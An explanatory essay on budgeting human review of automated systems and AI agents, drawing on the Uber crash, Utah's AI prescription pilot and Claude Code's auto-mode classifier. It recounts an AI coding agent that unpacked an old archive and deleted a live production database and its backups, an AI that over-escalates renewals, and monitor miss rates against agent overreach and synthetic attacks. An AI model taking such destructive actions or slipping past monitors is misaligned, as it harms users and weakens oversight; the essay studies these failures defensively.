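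| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The car recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

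An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The car gave no warning when the delay began, so the design relied on the operator to notice the danger. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid interference between Volvo's radar and its own.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, so the same staff could cover twice as many hours of driving. This allowed Uber to run more test cars. But a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she was watching her phone.

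The NTSB attributed the Uber safety driver's distraction to automation complacency, or over-trust in a system that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Long stretches without an emergency may also have made a second person in the car seem less necessary.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so a weekly check of five minutes of video per operator would have taken each supervisor about 80 minutes. An operator who looked down a third of the time would probably have stood out. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. That number doesn't show how common violations were, because supervisors usually looked only after someone had reported a possible violation.

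Uber expressed regret and said it was committed to improving safety, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour.

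### Recommendations that are easier to accept

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should consider next and what action they might take. An official must accept or reject each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International examined documents that the Home Office disclosed and reported that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

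Suppose accepting a recommendation takes a ten-second click, and rejecting it takes the same click plus three minutes to write an explanation. Rejecting it then takes 19 times as long. Privacy International says officials have a backlog of cases and targets to meet, so an official who doubted a recommendation would be tempted to accept it anyway.

Explanations of rejections could help the Home Office find mistakes in the tool's rules, which may be a good reason to ask for them. Explanations of acceptances would help too, especially when accepting leads to action against someone. The Home Office could ask for these in a random sample of cases. Explaining 5% of 1,000 acceptances, at three minutes each, would take two and a half hours.

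In a reply quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", that staff consider every recommendation, and that they have no targets for how many to accept or reject. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a target for the number of cases cleared would also reward quick acceptance. But the criticism, which concerns the tool's design, shows only that officials have an incentive to rubber-stamp. Without figures on how long they spend on reviews or how often they accept bad recommendations, it doesn't show that they do so.

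Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator in August 2025, challenges how IPIC and a second tool use migrants' personal data. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the tools unlawfully.

### A deletion plan that nobody read

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud service. To save money, he wanted it to share some infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, an online learning community he also ran. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had advised against this.

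Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other infrastructure. Its "plan" command lists the proposed changes and its "apply" command carries them out, so a person can read the list before anything changes. Grigorev let Claude Code run both commands "instead of going through the plan manually", according to his account, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), as quoted by a reader in the discussion dsr12 started.

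The agent was supposed to remove duplicates. Fortune (2026) traced the failure to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the software could not distinguish the live system from what was safe to delete. A reader's comment on alexeyondata, Grigorev's newsletter, explains that the agent unpacked an old archive that pointed Terraform at the live system. Terraform then carried out the command as written. Grigorev said in a public statement, reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, that the deletion erased two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

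Nobody else required Grigorev to read the plan, and he had the authority and knowledge to stop it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he teaches Terraform and knew the project so well that running the command felt natural. Familiarity may have made the check seem unnecessary. He also stood to lose from a mistake, unlike Cigna, which passed much of the cost of a wrong denial on to patients. Making the reviewer bear the loss therefore doesn't guarantee a careful review.

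Reading the plan would probably have been worthwhile. If it took five minutes at 80 dollars an hour, it would have cost about 7 dollars. Assuming that losing the database would cost 10,000 dollars and that Grigorev would always spot a deletion in the plan, reading every plan would save money if more than about one in 1,500 would delete the database. Blocking deletion of the live database would take less effort, because nobody would have to watch for a bad plan. Grigorev published a timeline of the incident and described the changes he had made to prevent another.

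### Blame and legitimacy

When review fails, the reviewer is an obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system's behaviour when that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, according to a summary from EPIC.

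The Uber case fits this description only in part. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator could have put down her phone, and might then have prevented the death. But she hadn't decided to remove the second operator, delay the braking or leave the recordings unwatched. Firing her would not have changed those decisions, and the next operator would have faced the same conditions. Grigorev's case fits less well, because he controlled the whole arrangement.

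In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that put people in this position and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Requiring it can then make a faulty system seem legitimate, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system works. The Home Office's reply has this weakness, because a member of staff can consider every recommendation and still reject few of the bad ones.

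Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively. For a system like PXDX, doctors could read the full records for a random sample of 500 proposed denials. At ten minutes each, this would take 83 hours, less than the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors apparently spent on 300,000 denials. If 10% of the sampled denials were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%. The insurer could then decide which kinds of claim needed a proper review and which the software could handle alone.

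A review requirement that an organisation ignores can still help the people it was meant to protect. The fiduciary claim against Cigna survived because its health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. If the plans had let software decide, the patients would have had a weaker case. Also specifying which records the doctor must read would make it harder to argue that a click was enough.

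## Setting an agent's autonomy from a budget of review

A company can work out how much its agents may do alone from the review time it has. Suppose the payment company has two reviewers, each with six usable hours a day. At three minutes a case, they can review 240 cases a day. If the company's agents take 3,000 actions a day, the reviewers can check at most 8% of them, and the company needs a plan for the rest.

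### Spending the budget

The company should first list the kinds of action its agents take and ban the ones they don't need. Suppose agents try to delete old payment records ten times a day. The company should ban these deletions, even though reviewing them could prevent very expensive mistakes. Software can enforce the ban without using any reviewer time, and a clerk who wants a record deleted can do it in about as long as a review takes.

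For everything else, the company divides the expected loss that a check avoids by the minutes the check takes. For example, a reviewer who phones the supplier about a change of bank details might take eight minutes and catch 80% of errors. If 1% of changes are wrong and each wrong one costs $15,000, the check avoids $120 of expected loss, or $15 a minute. These figures and the others in the table are hypothetical, and a real company would take them from its own records.

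| Action | Number a day | Loss avoided per review | Minutes per review | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | 20 | $120 | 8 | $15.00 |
| Pay an invoice that doesn't match its order | 80 | $40 | 4 | $10.00 |
| Make a first payment to a new supplier | 60 | $30 | 5 | $6.00 |
| Pay an invoice that matches its order | 840 | $1.60 | 1.5 | $1.07 |
| Run a script | 90 | $4 | 6 | $0.67 |
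| Email a supplier | 500 | $0.32 | 1 | $0.32 |
| Assign an expense to a budget category | 1,400 | $0.12 | 1 | $0.12 |

The two reviewers have 720 minutes. The company should set aside about 72 of them for random samples and planted errors, which it needs to keep its estimates of error and detection rates up to date. The bank changes take 160 minutes and the mismatched invoices take 320. The remaining 168 minutes are enough to review 33 of the 60 first payments.

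People therefore review 133 actions in advance, or 4.4% of the total. This is well below 8%, mainly because the actions most worth reviewing take longer than three minutes. Each day, the reviews avoid about $6,600 of expected loss, and the reviewers cost $960 at $80 an hour.

That leaves 27 first payments. Another minute of review would avoid $6 of loss and cost $1.33, so its shadow price is about $4.67. Reviewing them all would take another 135 minutes a day, which would cost $180 and avoid $810 of loss. Until the company buys that time, it could review the 33 riskiest first payments and let the others through, or have its agents take on fewer new suppliers. Holding the 27 payments until the next day would help only if that day were quieter.

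The company can use every minute of the review budget here because payments can wait until the afternoon. If agents need answers within minutes, it should leave perhaps a quarter of reviewers' time free, since queues grow quickly when reviewers are always busy.

The ranking is also more reliable than the figures in it. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, reviewing bank changes and mismatched invoices would still prevent more in losses than the $1.33 a minute it costs. First payments would no longer be worth reviewing, since that would prevent only $1.02 in losses a minute.

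### What to do with the rest

Reviewing the actions in the last four rows of the table costs more than it saves. These actions can still lose a lot of money, so each needs some other control.

The company can undo a wrong budget category, provided the software keeps the old value and someone corrects the mistake before the accounts close. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the same reasoning to code. Its agent may edit files inside a project without a check because developers can see and reverse the edits later, though in either case someone has to notice the mistake in time.

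Scripts are different because their damage may be permanent and a reviewer can rarely predict it. The table assumes that 1% of scripts each do $2,000 of damage and that reviewers catch a fifth of these. Without controls, scripts would cost the company $1,800 a day. Reviewing all 90 of the day's scripts would take nine hours and save only $360. A sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems, could prevent nearly all of the damage. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

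An automated check can read all 500 emails and stop any that contain bank details. The company can pay matching invoices without review and sample them afterwards. If reviewers spend 60 of the reserved minutes on this sampling, they can check 40 invoices a day, or 400 in ten working days. They would find about one error at the assumed error rate of 0.4%, or about six if the rate rose to 2%.

The same agent now has several levels of autonomy. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the clerk is an approver for bank changes and an observer for budget categories. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar division, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review irreversible, unfamiliar or external ones. If "external" is read literally, a person would have to review every email, which would take more than eight of the twelve hours, so the term needs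 a narrower definition. That report also recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep the skills to judge the agent's work.

### How much evidence justifies more autonomy

A kind of action can move to a higher level of autonomy once the company has good evidence that its error rate is below the escalation threshold. If an agent fails in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases is

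(1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *n* = 250, this chance is 5% when *f* is about 1.2%. So if perfect reviewers find no failures in 250 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer.

Real reviewers miss some failures, so the company has to divide the bound by the detection rate. The bound is 1.5% if reviewers catch 80% of failures and 8.8% if they catch 13.6%. At the lower detection rate, an agent that failed once in every 20 cases would still have an 18% chance of finishing the review with no detected failures.

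The detection rate is an estimate. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would put the bound at 1.8%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

Whether any of these bounds is low enough depends on the loss. At the reviewer's wage, the threshold for a first payment is about 0.67%. Showing that the agent's error rate is below that would take 560 reviews with no errors found, or 17 working days at 33 reviews a day. For bank changes, the threshold is about 0.09%, which would take roughly 4,200 such reviews, or 210 working days at 20 a day. At the error rates assumed in the table, reviewers would find errors long before then, and the company would keep reviewing.

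One failure doesn't have to end the trial, but it weakens the evidence. If perfect reviewers find one failure in 250 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.9%. A company that restarted the count after every failure would eventually get a clean run by luck. Testing many kinds of action at once can also produce clean runs by luck. If 20 kinds each had a true failure rate of 1.2%, about one would pass the 250-case test.

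The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. A new version of the model, suppliers in another country or a new kind of fraud could make the old record a poor guide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests companies might assess an agent as they would an apprentice, by gathering evidence as it works instead of approving it once in advance. READY's qualification test is similar, though it sets a lower bound on the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together.

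The company should decide beforehand which results would lead it to reduce the agent's autonomy again. For the matching invoices, it might bring back full review if the ten-day sample turned up four or more errors. At the original error rate, the sample would contain that many errors by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 88% of the time if the error rate had risen to 2%.

### Utah's prescription renewals

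Utah has been testing a plan in which review tapers off. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that can renew prescriptions a doctor has already written for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. In October 2025, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows one extension of up to a year, requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI, and lets either party end the arrangement at any time.

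Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes three phases of review. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the first phase as 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The difference matters because the pilot covers 192 drugs. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, doctors would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug. If they found no errors, they could put an upper bound of 1.2% on the overall error rate but would learn almost nothing about any particular drug. Reviewing 250 renewals in each of ten classes would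 take ten times as much work but give a separate bound for each class.

In early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reported. According to a summary on Human Progress, at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, which means neither agreed with the other 3%. This measure is lenient, because if each doctor had independently agreed only 83% of the time, at least one of them would still have agreed in 97% of cases.

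A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error. About three months into the pilot, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that no reported disagreement carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk. But the doctors who produced the first five months of data worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review.

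The pilot was still in its first phase when those results came out. By October it was one of four medical AI pilots described in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Later phases would rely on much weaker evidence. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of the renewals were wrong, a 5% sample would contain none of the wrong ones in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would contain none in about 37%. If the AI still escalated 28% of requests, doctors would also have to handle 280 of every 1,000, several times as many as they would review in the sample. Doctors judged 31% of the early escalations to be overcautious, so reducing these would save more time than shrinking the sample.

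Doctors' organisations object to the taper itself. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill and declined to suspend the pilot, as the law firm Hooper Lundy reported.

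The Office did propose different rules for different drugs. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding and recent procedures, and any worrying answer would send the request to a doctor. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. This is close to giving each kind of action its own level of autonomy, and it makes more sense than one taper for all 192 drugs.

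The memorandum also acknowledges that a pharmacy's dispensing record leaves out test results, such as those that show failing kidneys. If the reviewing doctors see only that record and the patient's answers, they may agree with the AI because both lack the information that would change the decision. The Office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records but recommended only encouraging it, since many patients have no regular doctor whose records the system could retrieve.

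### An automated check in place of a person

Claude Code's auto mode shows how software can take over most approvals. Without any check, the agent can read and search files, edit files inside the project, and run commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program. Other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block them.

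The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate filter checks for such instructions before the agent reads them. Without the removed text, the classifier may lack useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

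The check has a fast first pass that errs towards blocking and a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second pass raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

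In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

The safety company Apollo Research later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

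Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. The 17% is probably more relevant to ordinary overreach by an agent, but it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, the process stops. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks, so reaching the limit usually means something is wrong. The user then has to take over a session they may not have been following.

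### Shared blind spots and high stakes

A second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI judge's errors can be correlated with those of the system it assesses. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second check instead misses half of the dangerous actions that the first missed, 5% get through. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents one kind of shared error, but both models could still misread the user's instruction.

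A different kind of control may help more than a second AI model or a person who clicks through prompts. For example, a sandbox without network access prevents a data leak even if both models consider the upload harmless.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the 13.6% detection rate of its paid testers. The testers were approving a stream of mostly routine requests, and a company can spend much more time on a few important changes.

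Suppose one production change in 1,000 would cause $1 million of damage and the automated check misses 17% of these. Each change that passes the check carries an expected loss of about $170. A 20-minute review costs $27, so it is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least 16% of the dangerous changes that the check missed. If the damage would be only $10,000, the expected loss is $1.70 and the same review would cost more than it could save.

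Someone must also be responsible for the actions nobody reviews, because an AI system can't lose a licence or pay damages. Under Utah's agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI. This is reasonable if the doctor never saw the case, but then the company needs to be responsible. Doctronic's terms of service said it could not be liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

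The payment company should likewise make a manager responsible for each kind of action that agents take alone, including the choice of threshold and the results of the samples. Otherwise the clerk on duty may get the blame for a payment that the company chose not to show them.

### Charging for review

The procedure so far takes the number of actions as given. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that institutions where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, should instead limit how much work reaches reviewers. AI makes submissions easy to write, but people still have to review them.

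Review is adequate only if the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs is no greater than the reviewers' time. If this workload grows by a fraction *g* each year and capacity stays the same, the workload exceeds capacity after

ln(capacity ÷ initial workload) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

An office that uses half of its capacity, with a workload growing 30% a year, will reach full capacity in about 2.6 years. Doubling its staff would add another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give it five years without any new staff. Naito also proves that linear growth in capacity can't keep up with compound growth in workload forever.

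Naito's proposal has three parts: a score for the burden of each submission, a cap on total review time, and a penalty for submissions that exceed normal limits. The score uses only features that software can count, such as pages and references, so nobody has to judge the content. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In the paper's illustration, a verified person must wait 16 hours to submit something eight times over the threshold.

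Naito chose waiting because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many people. The paper presents waiting only as proof that such a system is possible, and says a better method is needed because waiting burdens disabled people and people in remote areas. In simulations with assumed figures, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. If submitters learned to evade the score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs.

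A company that runs its own agents has an easier problem, because it can slow them down. Naito excludes cases in which an institution controls the volume of its work. But a large company may have many departments sending work to one review team, and it could charge them for each review. In the example, an extra minute of review is worth $6, so a five-minute check would cost a department $30.

Charging departments for each escalation could easily backfire. A department could save money by telling its agents to escalate less, which would hide risky actions from the reviewers. The company would have to charge for unreviewed risk as well, or set the escalation thresholds centrally.

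Naito is also sceptical of using AI to check AI, because someone must verify the checker. Sampling partly answers this objection, since 250 clean reviews support the same 1.2% bound on the failure rate whether agents take 3,000 actions a day or 3 million. But at a given failure rate, more actions mean more failures. To show that there are no more than ten failures a day, reviewers who miss nothing would need about 900 clean reviews at 3,000 actions a day and about 9,000 at 30,000. If the harm depends on the total number of failures, sampling reduces the amount of review needed, but that amount still grows with the number of actions.

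### Strengthening the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning agents and jobs around the people who oversee the agents. They argue that relying on an agent gradually weakens the skills needed to check it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents learn to produce work that discourages close inspection.

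The proposals would change both the software and the job. A reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, and the software might prompt them to say what evidence would change their mind at an important step. Reviewers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. A reviewer who missed a planted error might get a rest or more training. Managers would stop rewarding people for the number of approvals, and nobody would review work if they benefited from its approval.

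One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They agree that better displays would help, but doubt that displays alone can fix fatigue or lost skills. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because current safety rules still depend on oversight. Their proposals draw on research into automation and human attention, but the paper doesn't test whether the proposals work together for AI agents.

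These changes would use some of the oversight budget. If each of the payment company's reviewers took an hour a day for breaks and unaided practice, the team would lose 120 minutes of review time a day and have to drop 24 first-payment reviews, which avoid $720 of expected loss. To make up for this, the detection rate on the remaining reviews would have to rise from 80% to about 90%. The changes would also be worthwhile if they kept the detection rate from falling to 70%.

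A company could both charge for review and strengthen its reviewers, since the two address different problems. I think most companies should begin by reducing requests, because they can do that immediately and better questions would do little to help a reviewer with 1,000 cases a day. Once reviewers see only the cases that matter, improving how they review them is likely to help more.

### Article 14 as a minimum

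The law requires some oversight regardless of its cost. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or reverse its decisions. A company can still review some cases in advance and sample others, because the article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action.

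The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company therefore has to check which date the current law sets for its system.

Ranking reviews by the loss they avoid can't replace this duty. Suppose the two reviewers also oversee an agent that screens job applicants. A wrongly rejected applicant may cost the company almost nothing, so under the ranking those cases would get no review time. The company should reserve the time that effective oversight needs before it ranks anything. If that takes 90 minutes a day, the reviewers will check 18 fewer first payments and avoid $540 less in losses. The company can hire someone to recover that loss or run fewer agents, but it can't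 use the $540 to justify leaving the screening agent unsupervised.
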